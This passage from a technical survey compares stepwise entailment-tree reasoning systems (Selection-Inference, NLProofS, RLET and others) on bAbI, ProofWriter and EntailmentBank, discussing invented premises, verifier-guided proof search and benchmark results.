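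Choosing premises by label guarantees that a premise is real, but not that it is useful. The conference version of *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2023) includes human ratings that assess the two separately. Two of the researchers read 50 outputs for each of five tasks from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories and puzzles, and compared Selection-Inference (SI) with chain-of-thought prompting (CoT).

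| bAbI task | Premises in context, CoT / SI (%) | Valid selection, CoT / SI (%) | Correct inference, CoT / SI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 82 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 96 |
| Two supporting facts | 68 / 100 | 12 / 24 | 16 / 24 |
| Three supporting facts | 6 / 100 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 2 |
| Deduction | 62 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 68 / 100 |
| Induction | 42 / 100 | 52 / 62 | 52 / 58 |

In the third row, only 6% of chain-of-thought outputs took all their premises from the context. Selection-Inference raised this to 100%, but it made a valid selection in only 12% of cases and a correct inference in 2%, no more often than chain-of-thought prompting did.

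### Ten tasks and a weak baseline

Creswell and colleagues tested the prompted system on the five bAbI tasks and on ProofWriter questions of depth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. An answer had to match the correct text exactly.

| Method | 7 billion parameters (%) | 280 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 2.94 | 33.84 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75 | – |

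A small model with Selection-Inference thus beats one 40 times its size. But the plain 7-billion-parameter baseline, at 2.94%, is weaker than it needs to be. The same model reached 59.21%, about level with Selection-Inference, when it only had to score the possible answers instead of writing one. Scoring is easier, since a guess can be right, but the result suggests that the 2.94% mostly reflects answers in the wrong form.

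The lead over chain-of-thought prompting has a similar problem. On ProofWriter, Selection-Inference scores 57.93% and the chain-of-thought baseline with the same model scores 15.73%. ProofWriter supplies half of the ten tasks, so this gap could account for roughly the whole lead on the average. But guessing would get about half of these true-or-false questions right, so a score of 15.73% probably means that many outputs did not match either answer. Selection-Inference cannot fail this way, because a program marks the statement as true if one of the conclusions matches it and as false otherwise. A run that derives nothing relevant still gets the false statements right.

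The human ratings are better evidence for the method. On average across the five bAbI tasks, raters found correct inferences in 56% of its outputs, compared with 38% for chain-of-thought prompting.

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) reported less favourable results in *LAMBADA*, which compares the prompted system with their own method of working back from the goal to the facts. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On the deepest questions, Selection-Inference was less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, by about 8% in relative terms on ProofWriter questions that allow the answer "unknown" and by about 36% on PrOntoQA, another set of artificial logic puzzles.

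Two faults seem to explain this. The share of successful inferences fell from step to step, as each new conclusion gave the model more sentences to choose from. The system also repeated conclusions. Kazemi and colleagues found that, when it wrongly answered "unknown" to depth-5 questions, only 29% of runs contained five different conclusions, and 7% contained the same conclusion five times. The method allows this because a pair of premises stays in the context after a step has used it.

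Chain-of-thought prompting got more answers right, but its proofs were often incorrect. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 depth-5 outputs with correct answers and found that only 28% had a correct proof. Even with a model of this size, the most common fault was a made-up fact or rule, which appeared in 48% of the outputs and usually gave a shortcut to the answer.

### Four fine-tuned models and an airport

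Scoring every sentence is slow, and prompting alone did not teach the model to select well. In their first paper, Creswell and colleagues had already fine-tuned a selection model to write sentence labels, as EntailmentWriter does. Creswell and Shanahan developed this into a full question-answering system with four separately trained parts, each based on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla.

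They also made EntailmentBank harder. In their version, EntailmentBankQA, the system receives the facts, the question and the answer options, but not the correct answer or the hypothesis built from it. Here is one of their examples, with simpler wording and with labels filled in:

```
CONTEXT
  sent0  A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes
  sent1  Airports have runways for airplanes
  sent2  More pathways usually mean less congestion

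QUESTION
  What would best reduce congestion at a busy airport?
  Options: feedback for pilots, information for
           passengers, more aircraft, more runways

STEP 1
  Selection:   sent0. We know that sent1.
  Conclusion:  An airport runway is a kind of pathway
               for airplanes  (becomes sent3)
  Halter:      not enough to answer

STEP 2
  Selection:   sent3. We know that sent2.
  Conclusion:  More runways at an airport usually mean
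               less congestion
  Halter:      enough to answer: more runways
```

The **selection model** reads the question and the context and writes a short string of labels. A program extracts the labels and replaces them with the sentences they stand for.

The **inference model** reads the result and nothing else. In step 1, it receives the two sentences about runways, so it has no congestion problem to solve and no list of options to borrow from. With $q$ for the question and $C_k$ for the context at step $k$, the two models and the update are

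$$s_k = \text{Select}(q, C_k), \qquad i_k = \text{Infer}(s_k), \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \cup \{i_k\}.$$

The question affects the conclusion $i_k$ only through the choice of $s_k$.

The **halter** decides when to stop. After each step, it reads the question and the newest conclusion and predicts whether they are enough for an answer. The conclusion from step 1 isn't enough because it doesn't mention congestion, so the system runs another step. Once step 2 produces a sufficient conclusion, the halter receives a second prompt with that conclusion and the four options, but without the question, and picks the option that most closely matches the conclusion. If the system reaches its step limit without a sufficient conclusion, it answers "Unknown".

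The **value function** guides a beam search over different selections. It takes the context, the question and the reasoning so far, and scores the reasoning by the log-probability it assigns to the word "correct". The runway trace scored −0.022, or a probability of about 98%, even though the annotators had combined the same three facts in a different order.

Creswell and Shanahan trained the value function using the reference proofs as correct examples. They made incorrect examples by replacing a premise with a random statement from the context and letting the inference model draw a conclusion from the altered selection. A step counts as correct only if it is valid and lies on the reference path, so the score reflects both whether the step follows and whether the annotators took it.

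### Labels and invented premises

Creswell and Shanahan counted how often Selection-Inference and three single-pass systems used a fact that was not in the context. The Proof + Answer baseline writes a whole proof and then the answer. Proof Only writes just the proof, and the halter produces the answer. Both baselines write out their premises in words. The third system is EntailmentWriter, extended to give an answer after its tree.

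| System | Problems with made-up facts, Task 1 (%) | Problems with made-up facts, Task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof + Answer | 10 | 60 |
| Proof Only with halter | 15 | 23 |
| Proof Only with halter and search | 18 | 40 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 3 | 0 |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 1 | 0 |
| Selection-Inference with halter and search | 1 | 0 |

The 60% figure is an extreme case, because that baseline answers only 7.8% of Task 2 questions correctly, well below the about 25% expected from guessing among four options. It seems to have broken down when given distractors. The Proof Only baseline works much better and is a fairer comparison, but it still makes up facts in 23% of Task 2 problems.

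EntailmentWriter invents almost no premises, even though it writes everything in one pass with the question in view. Using labels is therefore enough to prevent nearly all invented premises, without choosing premises in a separate call or hiding the question from the inference model. The remaining 1% for Selection-Inference probably comes from badly formed label strings, which a program could filter out.

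Models can also produce real premises without labels. On ProofWriter, both baselines that write in words instead of labels made up facts in at most 4% of problems at any depth. ProofWriter's sentences follow a few templates, so a model can learn to copy them reliably. EntailmentBank has more varied sentences and far fewer training examples.

Search made the Proof Only baseline worse, raising its hallucination rate on Task 2 from 23% to 40%. This may be because the value function's incorrect training examples contained misplaced facts from the context but no invented ones. It had no examples showing that an invented premise is a fault, so it could well give a high score to a made-up fact that leads to the answer.

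Labels also don't guarantee that the conclusion follows from the premises. Creswell and Shanahan found that EntailmentWriter often "cheats" on ProofWriter by writing a conclusion that helps answer the question but doesn't follow. In one example, the question is whether the dog does not chase the dog. In the last step, the model cites the rule that nice things chase the cow and an earlier, unsupported conclusion that the dog chases the cow, then concludes that the dog does not chase the dog. Once the model has written a false conclusion, it can cite it as a premise, and a count of invented premises will not include it.

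### Answers without the facts

A proof may also have no influence on the answer that follows it. To test for this, Creswell and Shanahan withheld the facts the systems needed. For EntailmentBankQA, they replaced each context with one from a different problem. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules but removed the facts, which makes a valid proof impossible.

| Correct answers (%) | EntailmentBankQA, right context | EntailmentBankQA, wrong context | ProofWriter, full context | ProofWriter, rules only |
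|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

When given the wrong context, the two single-pass systems keep almost half of their correct answers. Their input includes the question when they generate the answer, so they can produce one whether or not the proof supports it. Selection-Inference must take its answer from the last conclusion, and a conclusion drawn from unrelated facts seldom matches any of the options.

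The 30.0% and 23.0% are close to the guessing rate, so they are not evidence that these systems memorized the answers in training. Selection-Inference can score below that rate because it can answer "Unknown". The test does show that the single-pass systems keep answering when they have nothing to reason from, and a user who reads only the answer would not notice.

The ProofWriter result is more damaging for the baselines. Removing every fact lowers Proof + Answer's score by only four points and barely changes EntailmentWriter's. EntailmentWriter was already close to chance, but Proof + Answer stays above 50%, so it must be getting information from the rules alone. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that it looks for a rule whose conclusion resembles the question.

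Selection-Inference may use the same shortcut. It answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of the rules-only cases and gave an answer in the other 30.3%. Since it scored 29.5%, nearly all of those answers were right, though none can have had a valid proof. The selection model reads the question, so it could pick a rule whose conclusion is the statement at issue or its negation. The inference model could then write down that conclusion without the facts the rule requires. If so, hiding the question from the inference model makes leakage harder, but some still occurs through the selection.

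### Accuracy with and without search

The Proof Only baseline uses the same halter, and in one version the same search, so comparing it with Selection-Inference nearly isolates the effect of working in steps.

| Final answers correct (%) | ProofWriter, depth 1 | ProofWriter, depth 3 | ProofWriter, depth 5 | EntailmentBankQA, Task 1 | EntailmentBankQA, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof Only with halter | 97.0 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 60.3 |
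| Selection-Inference with halter | 98.3 | 82.4 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Proof Only with halter and search | 98.7 | 90.3 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Selection-Inference with halter and search | 99.4 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 |

Without search, single-pass proofs score higher than Selection-Inference on everything except the shallow ProofWriter questions. At depth 5, they score 44.6% against 38.4%. Tafjord and colleagues found the opposite for ProofWriter, where the stepwise version was far better on deep proofs. But they trained on shallower questions than they tested, and their stepwise model derived everything it could. Selection-Inference has to pick the right premises early, which Creswell and colleagues found difficult in long proofs because it requires planning.

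In one failed run without search, the system was asked for the main function of a tree's trunk. The correct answer is support. The system picked a distractor about the walls of plant cells and concluded that the cell wall supports the plant. It then combined this with a fact about bark, concluded that the cell wall protects the plant, and repeated that inference until it ran out of steps and answered "Unknown".

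Search adds 25 points at depth 5 and 17 on Task 2, and puts Selection-Inference ahead at every ProofWriter depth. On Task 2, the single-pass proofs still lead by 76.2% to 72.9%, though a gap of this size could be due to chance if the test used all 340 EntailmentBank questions. Despite their similar accuracy, the single-pass proofs are less trustworthy because 40% of them contain made-up facts, compared with almost none of the Selection-Inference traces.

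Neither system could have scored much higher on EntailmentBankQA, because the halter picks the right option only 88.8% of the time even when given the annotators' own proofs. In one case, given the statement that more heat energy causes an ice cube to melt, it chose the option that the ice cube's melting point decreases instead of the option that the ice cube gains energy.

For users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, accuracy when the system does answer is more relevant. Excluding the "Unknown" cases, accuracy is 87.5% on Task 1, 83.7% on Task 2 and nearly perfect on ProofWriter.

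### Real premises and wrong conclusions

Choosing premises by label guarantees that a trace is connected, as long as the labels are well formed, because a label can refer only to a given fact or an earlier conclusion. The trace can still be invalid, because a language model can draw a wrong conclusion from real premises.

On ProofWriter, the inference model is at least 99.9% accurate when it gets suitable premises, but it can draw invalid conclusions from unsuitable ones. In an example from the first fine-tuned version, the selection model picked the rule that Erin is white if she is smart and rough, along with the facts that Erin is green and that Erin is rough. The inference model concluded that Erin is white, although nothing established that she is smart. The conclusion was true because another rule in the context makes all rough things white. The final answer was also right, so only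 a close reading of the step would have revealed the mistake.

Like SCSearch's step model, the inference model trains only on premises that support a conclusion, so it can do well in training by repeating the end of the rule without checking the facts.

The value function catches some of these errors but misses others. Creswell and Shanahan print the ten ProofWriter traces that it scored highest, and three of them contain an invalid step, though all ten lead to the right answer. In one of the three, the rule is that if something is green and needs the mouse, the mouse eats the cow. The selection cites a green dog and a bald eagle that needs the mouse, so neither animal is shown to meet both conditions. Low scores are also unreliable, since four of the five lowest-scoring traces are sound.

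Science facts are harder for the inference model. Given the annotators' premises, it reaches a conclusion that matches theirs in 64% of cases, by the BLEURT threshold that Dalvi and colleagues introduced. Some of the conclusions that don't match will still be valid, but Creswell and Shanahan did not have people rate the steps, so their system's step validity can't be compared with SCSearch's or METGEN's.

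The printed examples include some clear failures. The highest-scoring three-step trace on Task 1 is about the kind of air that forms over the ocean near the equator. Its first step combines the facts that air around the equator gets direct sunlight and that air formed near the ocean is humid, and concludes that air formed near the ocean gets direct sunlight. This doesn't follow, because most of the ocean is not near the equator. The trace ends by concluding that this air would be warm. The halter then chose "moist and warm", although the conclusion it received did not mention moisture.

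Creswell and colleagues say the prompted system fails mainly at selection, and later work has tried to make selection easier. *LogicTree* (2025) breaks the choice of premises into smaller choices and measures selection and inference separately. Both became more accurate, which fits the Erin example, where a poor selection led to a bad inference.

Unsupported conclusions may also be harder to detect than invented premises. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about a given text, scores grounding errors and inference errors separately. When Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, judged one step at a time, it scored 70.2 out of 100 for categorising grounding errors and 48.7 for inference errors. The two scores were almost equal (58.9 and 58.1) when the model judged all the steps at once, so the difference depends on the set-up.

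## NLProofS: checking each step and searching for the best proof

FaiRR, SCSearch and Selection-Inference all hide the goal from the component that writes conclusions. NLProofS (Natural Language Proof Search), a 2022 system by Yang and colleagues, instead gives the goal to the model that writes each step and uses a second model, the verifier, to catch steps that don't follow. It then searches for the proof whose weakest step is as strong as possible.

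### Valid steps and useful steps

The design responds to a trade-off. A model that receives the hypothesis tends to write steps that lead towards it, whether or not they follow. A model that doesn't receive it writes more valid steps, but many of them are no use for the proof. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an example about solar energy:

```
HYPOTHESIS
  Solar is a kind of renewable energy for heating homes

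PREMISES
  sent1  Homes are buildings
  sent5  Energy is used for heating buildings

POSSIBLE CONCLUSIONS
  a  Solar is used for heating homes
  b  Homes are buildings that can be heated using energy
  c  Energy is used for heating homes
```

Conclusion (a) is invalid because it mentions solar energy, which comes from the hypothesis and not the premises. Conclusion (b) is valid, but the paper classes it as irrelevant. This is a little harsh, since (b) contains nearly the same information as (c), the conclusion in the reference tree. A clearer example of a useless step would be combining two facts about coal and wind that the tree doesn't need.

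Yang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why stepwise systems had done well on artificial rules but not on EntailmentBank. Ordinary sentences can be combined in far more ways than template sentences, so a model that isn't given the goal can draw more conclusions that don't lead to it. However, they did not train a version of NLProofS without the goal, so they did not measure the trade-off directly. Hiding the goal may also do less harm than they imply if another component uses it to choose the premises, as SCSearch's heuristic does.

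### The prover and the verifier

The prover, the model that writes the steps, is a T5-large. It receives the hypothesis, all the facts and the steps so far, and writes the next step in the usual format, such as `sent1 & sent5 -> int1: energy is used for heating homes;`.

Each step of a reference tree serves as the target in some of the prover's training examples. The partial proof in the input must contain every step below the target, but not the target itself or anything above it. Steps in other branches are optional, so the training program includes or omits them at random. The prover thus learns to continue from many different partial proofs, as it will need to during the search.

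In NLProofS, the prover uses beam search to propose several candidate steps. A program discards the malformed ones, including any that cite a label that doesn't exist yet.

The verifier is a RoBERTa-large model that scores the validity of one step at a time, from 0 to 1. It receives only the step's premises, in random order, and the conclusion, without the uncited facts or the rest of the proof. If the prover copies a date from the hypothesis into the conclusion, as EntailmentWriter may have done in the new-moon example, the verifier scores that conclusion against premises that contain no date.

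In the final step, the hypothesis is the conclusion, so the verifier compares its text with the cited premises. A proof that ends too early should therefore get a low score.

### Invalid steps for training

EntailmentBank has thousands of valid steps but no invalid ones, and a classifier needs both. Yang and colleagues produce the invalid steps automatically by altering valid ones. Applied to the eruption example, the alterations look like this:

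| Alteration | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (valid step) | Eruptions produce ash clouds; ash clouds block sunlight | Eruptions block sunlight |
| Remove a premise | Eruptions produce ash clouds | Eruptions block sunlight |
| Swap a premise | Eruptions produce ash clouds; eruptions emit lava | Eruptions block sunlight |
| Copy a premise | Eruptions produce ash clouds; ash clouds block sunlight | Ash clouds block sunlight |

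The program picks the replacement premise from the other available facts using BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The replacement is therefore usually on topic, so the verifier can't rely on rejecting premises that look out of place. The three alterations correspond to the main faults in EntailmentWriter's steps: missing premises, unsupported conclusions and premise copying.

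This method needs no human labelling, but some of the labels will be wrong, since many readers would accept a step even with the premise missing. The altered steps also cover only some kinds of error. Each conclusion was either written by an annotator or already among the premises, so the verifier never trains on garbled conclusions or on ones that claim slightly more than the right premises support. It may be less reliable on such steps.

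### Scoring a whole proof

The score of a step $s$ is the average of two numbers, the verifier's score $v(s)$ and the likelihood $p(s)$ that the prover gave the step in beam search:

$$\text{scr}(s) = \frac{v(s) + p(s)}{2}.$$

Every sentence in the proof also has a score. Given facts score 1. If a step $s$ derives a conclusion $u$ from the premises $u_1, \dots, u_l$, the conclusion's score is

$$\text{scr}(u) = \min\big(\text{scr}(s),\, \text{scr}(u_1),\, \dots,\, \text{scr}(u_l)\big).$$

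The score of the proof is the score of the hypothesis at its root, which equals the lowest step score anywhere in the tree.

The solar example has a three-step proof, in which int1 is "Energy is used for heating homes" and int2 is "Solar is a kind of renewable energy". Suppose that the prover first derives int1 from the wrong premises, sent1 and sent3 ("Wind is a kind of energy"), and that the search later finds the right ones:

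```
BEFORE
  sent1 + sent3 -> int1    step 0.3
                           int1  = min(0.3, 1, 1)     = 0.3
  sent2 + sent4 -> int2    step 0.7
                           int2  = min(0.7, 1, 1)     = 0.7
  int1 + int2 -> hypot     step 0.9
                           hypot = min(0.9, 0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

AFTER
  sent1 + sent5 -> int1    step 0.6
                           int1  = min(0.6, 1, 1)     = 0.6
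  sent2 + sent4 -> int2    step 0.7
                           int2  = min(0.7, 1, 1)     = 0.7
  int1 + int2 -> hypot     step 0.9
                           hypot = min(0.9, 0.6, 0.7) = 0.6
```

The step scores in the second proof come from Yang and colleagues' illustration, and the weak first step is made up. Replacing that step doubles the proof's score. A better derivation of int2 would not have changed the score, because int1 would still have been the weakest point.

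Taking the minimum ignores how errors accumulate, so a proof with ten steps that each score 0.9 gets the same score as a proof with one such step. Multiplying the scores would account for this, but it would also favour short proofs, and these models already tend to finish too early. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as one simple option and leave alternatives to later work.

### Searching the proof graph

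The search stores its results in a proof graph, which can hold many more steps than a single proof needs. Each conclusion in the graph has at most one step leading to it, the best that the search has found so far. The search works as follows:

1. The prover writes a complete proof greedily, one step at a time, and the program enters it in the graph with its scores.
2. The program samples a partial proof from the graph that it has not tried before. It goes through the conclusions from the top down, picks each with a probability of 0.5, and adds everything that a chosen conclusion depends on.
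3. The prover proposes several next steps for this partial proof, and the program scores them.
4. If a step's conclusion is new, the program adds it to the graph. If the conclusion is already there with a lower score, the new step replaces the old one, and the program updates every score that depends on it. Otherwise, the program ignores the step.
5. The program returns to the second stage, unless none of the proposed steps changed the graph. In that case, it stops and extracts the best proof of the hypothesis.

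In the solar example, the program might sample a partial proof that contains int2 but not int1. The prover then tries again to derive int1, this time from sent1 and sent5. The resulting sentence is already in the graph with a score of 0.3, so the better step replaces the old one and the hypothesis's score rises to 0.6. If the prover had worded the conclusion differently, the program would have added it to the graph as a new sentence, and the search would have needed another step to connect it to the hypothesis.

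A bad conclusion may stay in the graph, as it may in SCSearch's queue, but its low score limits the score of every proof that uses it. Unlike SCSearch, NLProofS starts with a complete proof and tries to improve it, so it returns a proof even when the best one is poor. A user who would prefer no proof to a bad one has to set a minimum score.

The scoring rule also prevents circular arguments. No conclusion can score higher than the sentences it depends on, so a step that uses a conclusion to support one of its own premises can never raise that premise's score, and the program ignores the step. But the rule applies to exact sentences, so a proof could still be circular if it restated a sentence in different words.

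### Human ratings of the steps

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 steps from each of three systems and rated them by hand to test whether the verifier reduces invalid steps.

| System | Valid steps (%) |
|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 43 |
| NLProofS without search or verifier | 65 |
| Full NLProofS | 77 |

The 22-point gain in the second row is too large to be due to chance, but it can't all be credited to working in steps, because EntailmentWriter is Dalvi and colleagues' original system, and Yang and colleagues' own version of the single-pass method matches the reference trees considerably more often. They didn't have that version's steps rated. The further 12-point gain from the search and the verifier is a cleaner comparison because it is between two versions of the same system, but with 100 steps each, a difference of this size could just about be due to chance. Unlike Bostrom and colleagues,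 Yang and colleagues don't mention hiding from the raters which system wrote each step.

METGEN and NLProofS can be compared through EntailmentWriter, which Hong and colleagues also included in their ratings. METGEN led it by 32 points and NLProofS by 34. Showing the prover the goal and checking its steps thus seems to produce about as many valid steps as using METGEN's modules, which mostly don't see the goal, and does so without METGEN's extra training data.

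Since 77% of steps are valid, about 50% of trees should have no errors, by the calculation used for SCSearch. NLProofS matches the reference on only 33.3% of Task 2 questions, so the trees that don't match probably include many sound ones.

### Stepwise generation and search, measured separately

NLProofS scores 33.3% on Task 2, compared with 20.9% for EntailmentWriter on the same size of T5. To see where the improvement comes from, Yang and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, using the same code throughout. They trained each version five times, and the ± figures are standard deviations across the runs.

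| Version | Leaves AllCorrect (%) | Steps AllCorrect (%) | Overall AllCorrect (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 45.6 | 29.7 | 27.1 ± 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Stepwise, no search | 56.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 ± 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Search with prover score only | 55.8 | 33.8 | 31.9 ± 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Search with verifier score only | 57.8 | 30.4 | 29.7 ± 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Full NLProofS | 58.8 | 34.4 | 33.3 ± 1.5 | 4.4 |

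Half of NLProofS's 12.4-point lead over EntailmentWriter comes from rewriting the single-pass method in new code with different training settings. This raised the score from 20.9% to 27.1% without stepwise generation or a verifier. Stepwise generation then adds 4.7 points, and the search adds 1.5. The stepwise gain is well beyond the variation between runs, but the gain from search is only about one standard deviation, or five of the 340 test trees.

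Stepwise generation helps most with choosing facts. It raises the share of trees with perfect leaves by 11 points and the share with perfect steps by only 4.

The search helps only when it uses both scores. Searching with the prover's likelihood alone gives the same result as not searching, probably because the prover assigns high likelihood to its own mistakes. Searching with the verifier's score alone is two points worse than not searching. The leaves are almost as good, but fewer trees have the reference structure, probably because the verifier's score measures only whether a step follows, not whether the annotators would have chosen it. Some of the trees that lose points this way may be valid.

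The verifier-guided search raises step validity by 12 points but the automatic Overall AllCorrect score by only 1.5. The gains can differ this much because repairing a step raises Overall AllCorrect only if the whole tree then matches the reference.

Princeton NLP's *NLProofS* (2022), the system's code release, extends the comparison to the other tasks, with one trained model of each kind. METGEN's scores are the ones Yang and colleagues cite.

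| Overall AllCorrect (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 34.7 | 27.7 | 3.8 |
| Stepwise, no search | 36.8 | 33.8 | 5.9 |
| Full NLProofS | 38.2 | 34.4 | 6.8 |
| METGEN | 36.5 | 27.7 | 8.6 |

The three versions rank in the same order on every task, and stepwise generation helps most on Task 2, where the model has to pick the right facts from among distractors. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with their stepwise EntailmentWriter.

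On Task 1, where every fact belongs in the tree, adding search makes the selection of facts less accurate. The stepwise version uses exactly the right facts in 98.5% of trees without search, but in only 90.0% with it. The search looks for the proof with the highest score, and leaving out a fact can raise that score if the fact is only needed for a weak step. The overall score on the task still improves, so the search must fix more trees than it damages.

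### Why the verifier matters more with artificial rules

Yang and colleagues also trained NLProofS on ProofWriter's open-world rule worlds, with proofs up to depth 3. Each statement in these worlds can be true, false or unknown, but NLProofS can only write proofs. So they had it try to prove both the statement and its negation, which they formed by adding "I don't think" to the front. A simple linear classifier then picked the answer from the scores of the two proofs.

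| Version | Correct answers (%) | Correct proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 54.8 | 72.7 |
| Stepwise, no search | 64.3 | 84.2 |
| Search with prover score only | 67.0 | 91.4 |
| Search with verifier score only | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Full NLProofS | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Removing the verifier-guided search lowers answer accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, a far larger effect than on EntailmentBank. Nearly all of the drop comes from losing the verifier, since searching with the prover's score alone gives only 67.0%.

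This difference arises because every EntailmentBank hypothesis is provable, so the system only has to find a good proof, while in the rule worlds it also has to give a low score to any proof of a false statement. The prover was trained only on valid proofs, so it never had to do this. The verifier was trained to reject invalid steps, and its training data for the rule worlds include steps with a negated conclusion, the kind it has to reject here.

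On the simplest questions, which a given fact answers directly, the stepwise prover without search gets 99.6% of the proofs right but only 55.9% of the answers. This is probably because it cites the same fact for a statement and for its negation, with similar confidence in both. The scoring of proofs ignores the wording of conclusions, so it can count either proof as correct.

The 64.3% therefore reflects how Yang and colleagues turned proofs into answers, not how well stepwise generation works in general. Iterative ProofWriter, which isn't given the question and has no verifier, gets 99.8% of answers and 99.7% of proofs right with a T5 of the same size. At depth 3, its proofs are more accurate than NLProofS's (99.1% against 95.1%). Template sentences are so unambiguous that deriving every possible conclusion works at least as well as working toward the goal and checking each step.

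NLProofS also did well on Bostrom and colleagues' test with false goals, with an AUROC of 0.82 on Task 1 and 0.91 on Task 2. SCSearch scored 0.82 and 0.86 using a T5 model of the same size, and the single-pass model scored 0.53 and 0.65. Yang and colleagues advise caution about this result because a plain RoBERTa classifier trained for the task gets nearly everything right. They think the classifier can identify false goals because those goals share few words with the facts.

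### What holds NLProofS back

To find the weaker component, Yang and colleagues replaced each one with an "oracle" that had access to the reference trees. The oracle prover generates its usual candidates plus every reference step whose premises are available. The oracle verifier gives a perfect score to any step from the reference tree and scores other steps as before. They tested both on the Task 2 development set.

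| Version | Overall AllCorrect (%) |
|---|---|
| NLProofS | 37.1 |
| With oracle verifier | 37.9 |
| With oracle prover | 66.3 |
| With both | 75.2 |

The oracle prover adds 29.2 points and the oracle verifier only 0.8, so the main problem seems to be that the prover doesn't propose the right steps. But 0.8 is too low an estimate of how much the verifier matters, as Yang and colleagues point out, because giving a reference step a perfect score doesn't help if the prover never proposes that step. Once the oracle prover supplies the steps, the oracle verifier adds another 8.9 points.

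The 29.2 points probably overstate the prover's weakness too. The oracle supplies the annotators' own steps and the score measures agreement with the annotators, so some of the gain must come from matching their choice among several valid trees. The oracle verifier has a similar bias, since it doesn't count a valid step as valid if it differs even slightly from the reference.

One reason for the missing steps is that beam search produces candidates that are too alike. Because the verifier filters out bad steps, the prover can make more mistakes in exchange for more varied candidates. Yang and colleagues suggest decoding methods that encourage variety but do not test any.

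NLProofS's accuracy drops sharply once the reference tree has more than two steps, even for the leaves, which depend less on how the annotators arranged the tree. The search helps more with long proofs than with short ones, and it makes the proofs a little longer. On the development set, the full system's proofs average 2.9 steps, compared with 2.7 for the stepwise version without search and 3.2 for the reference trees.

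METGEN still scores higher on Task 3, with 8.6% against an average of 6.9% for NLProofS, a difference of about six of the 340 trees. The two systems find all the right leaves about equally often (8.7% and 8.2%), but when METGEN does, it almost always arranges them as the annotators did.

The search also doubles the time per question, from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds. Su, Liu and Guo (2025), in *Are LLMs Rigorous Logical Reasoners?*, measured a similar slowdown on newer hardware. A stepwise model alone took 294 seconds to process the Task 2 development set, while NLProofS took 430 seconds with search and 544 with search and the verifier.

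They also got the same score without search or a verifier by training a stepwise model from Flan-T5-Large, a version of T5-large with additional training on instructions. This model reached 33.5% on the Task 2 test set, so a better starting model seems to raise Overall AllCorrect by as much as the search does. But the verifier improves step validity far more than it improves this score, so the result doesn't show that the verifier is unnecessary.

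In 2022, general-purpose models without this training did much worse than NLProofS. With seven worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 matched 12.3% of the development trees and Codex, OpenAI's model for code, matched 14.4%, compared with 37.1% for NLProofS. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3 and Codex write each tree in a single pass, and seven examples give a model little chance to learn how the annotators build their trees.

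### A theorem prover as the verifier

A trained verifier can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. *Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows by the rules of formal logic. A general-purpose language model builds the entailment tree, splits its sentences into short statements and translates them into logical formulas. The theorem prover then checks the tree from the leaves up. If it can't prove a step, its error report helps identify the premises at fault, and the language model rewrites only those. Like the search in NLProofS, this method repairs a weak step without discarding the rest of the proof.

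On EntailmentBank, 17% to 23% of the explanations passed at first, depending on which of five language models wrote them. After repair, 69% to 79% passed. Quan and colleagues' baseline, an earlier method without the tree, reached only 13% to 28% after repair.

Formal logic allows no unstated knowledge, so an explanation can fail even if people would accept it. Even the first step of the eruption tree would fail without another premise, that whatever produces something that blocks sunlight also blocks sunlight. A mistake in translation can also make a sound step fail. The low initial rates therefore don't mean that people would reject four out of five explanations. On ProofWriter's template sentences, where both problems are smaller, 73% to 92% of the explanations passed at the first attempt.

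The rates after repair also need careful interpretation. The language model can make a step provable by rewriting its premises, so the finished proof may rest on statements that differ from the facts supplied. The theorem prover checks only the formulas, so if the translation changes the meaning of a sentence, the prover can accept a proof of an argument that the text doesn't make.

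## RLET, SEER, SPEH and ConDec: training on whole trees and on wrong steps

A verifier or a theorem prover catches a bad step only after a model has written it. Four systems published between 2022 and 2025 try to make the model choose or write better steps. Most stepwise systems learn from single steps taken from reference trees. In training, for example, NLProofS's prover never has to continue after its own mistake or learn from steps labeled as bad.

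RLET and SEER address the first problem by training on whole trees that the model builds itself. SPEH and ConDec mainly address the second by training on comparisons between better and worse steps.

### A reward for every step of a finished tree

RLET separates choosing premises from drawing conclusions, as SCSearch does. A selector based on DeBERTa reads the hypothesis with each possible pair of available sentences and picks one. A second model, BART-large, writes a conclusion from that pair alone. The conclusion then replaces the two premises in the set of available sentences.

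The selector first learns from the annotators' steps. It then builds complete trees by sampling from its own probabilities, and a program rewards or penalises each step once the tree is finished. This second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own choices rather than by copying examples.

The program matches each conclusion to one in the reference tree, as in EntailmentBank's scoring. The reward $r_k$ for step $k$ is 1 if the step's premises match those of the corresponding reference step, and −1 otherwise. The selector is then trained on the return, which adds the rewards of all later steps:

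$$R_k = \sum_{i=k}^{K} \gamma^{\,i-k}\, r_i.$$

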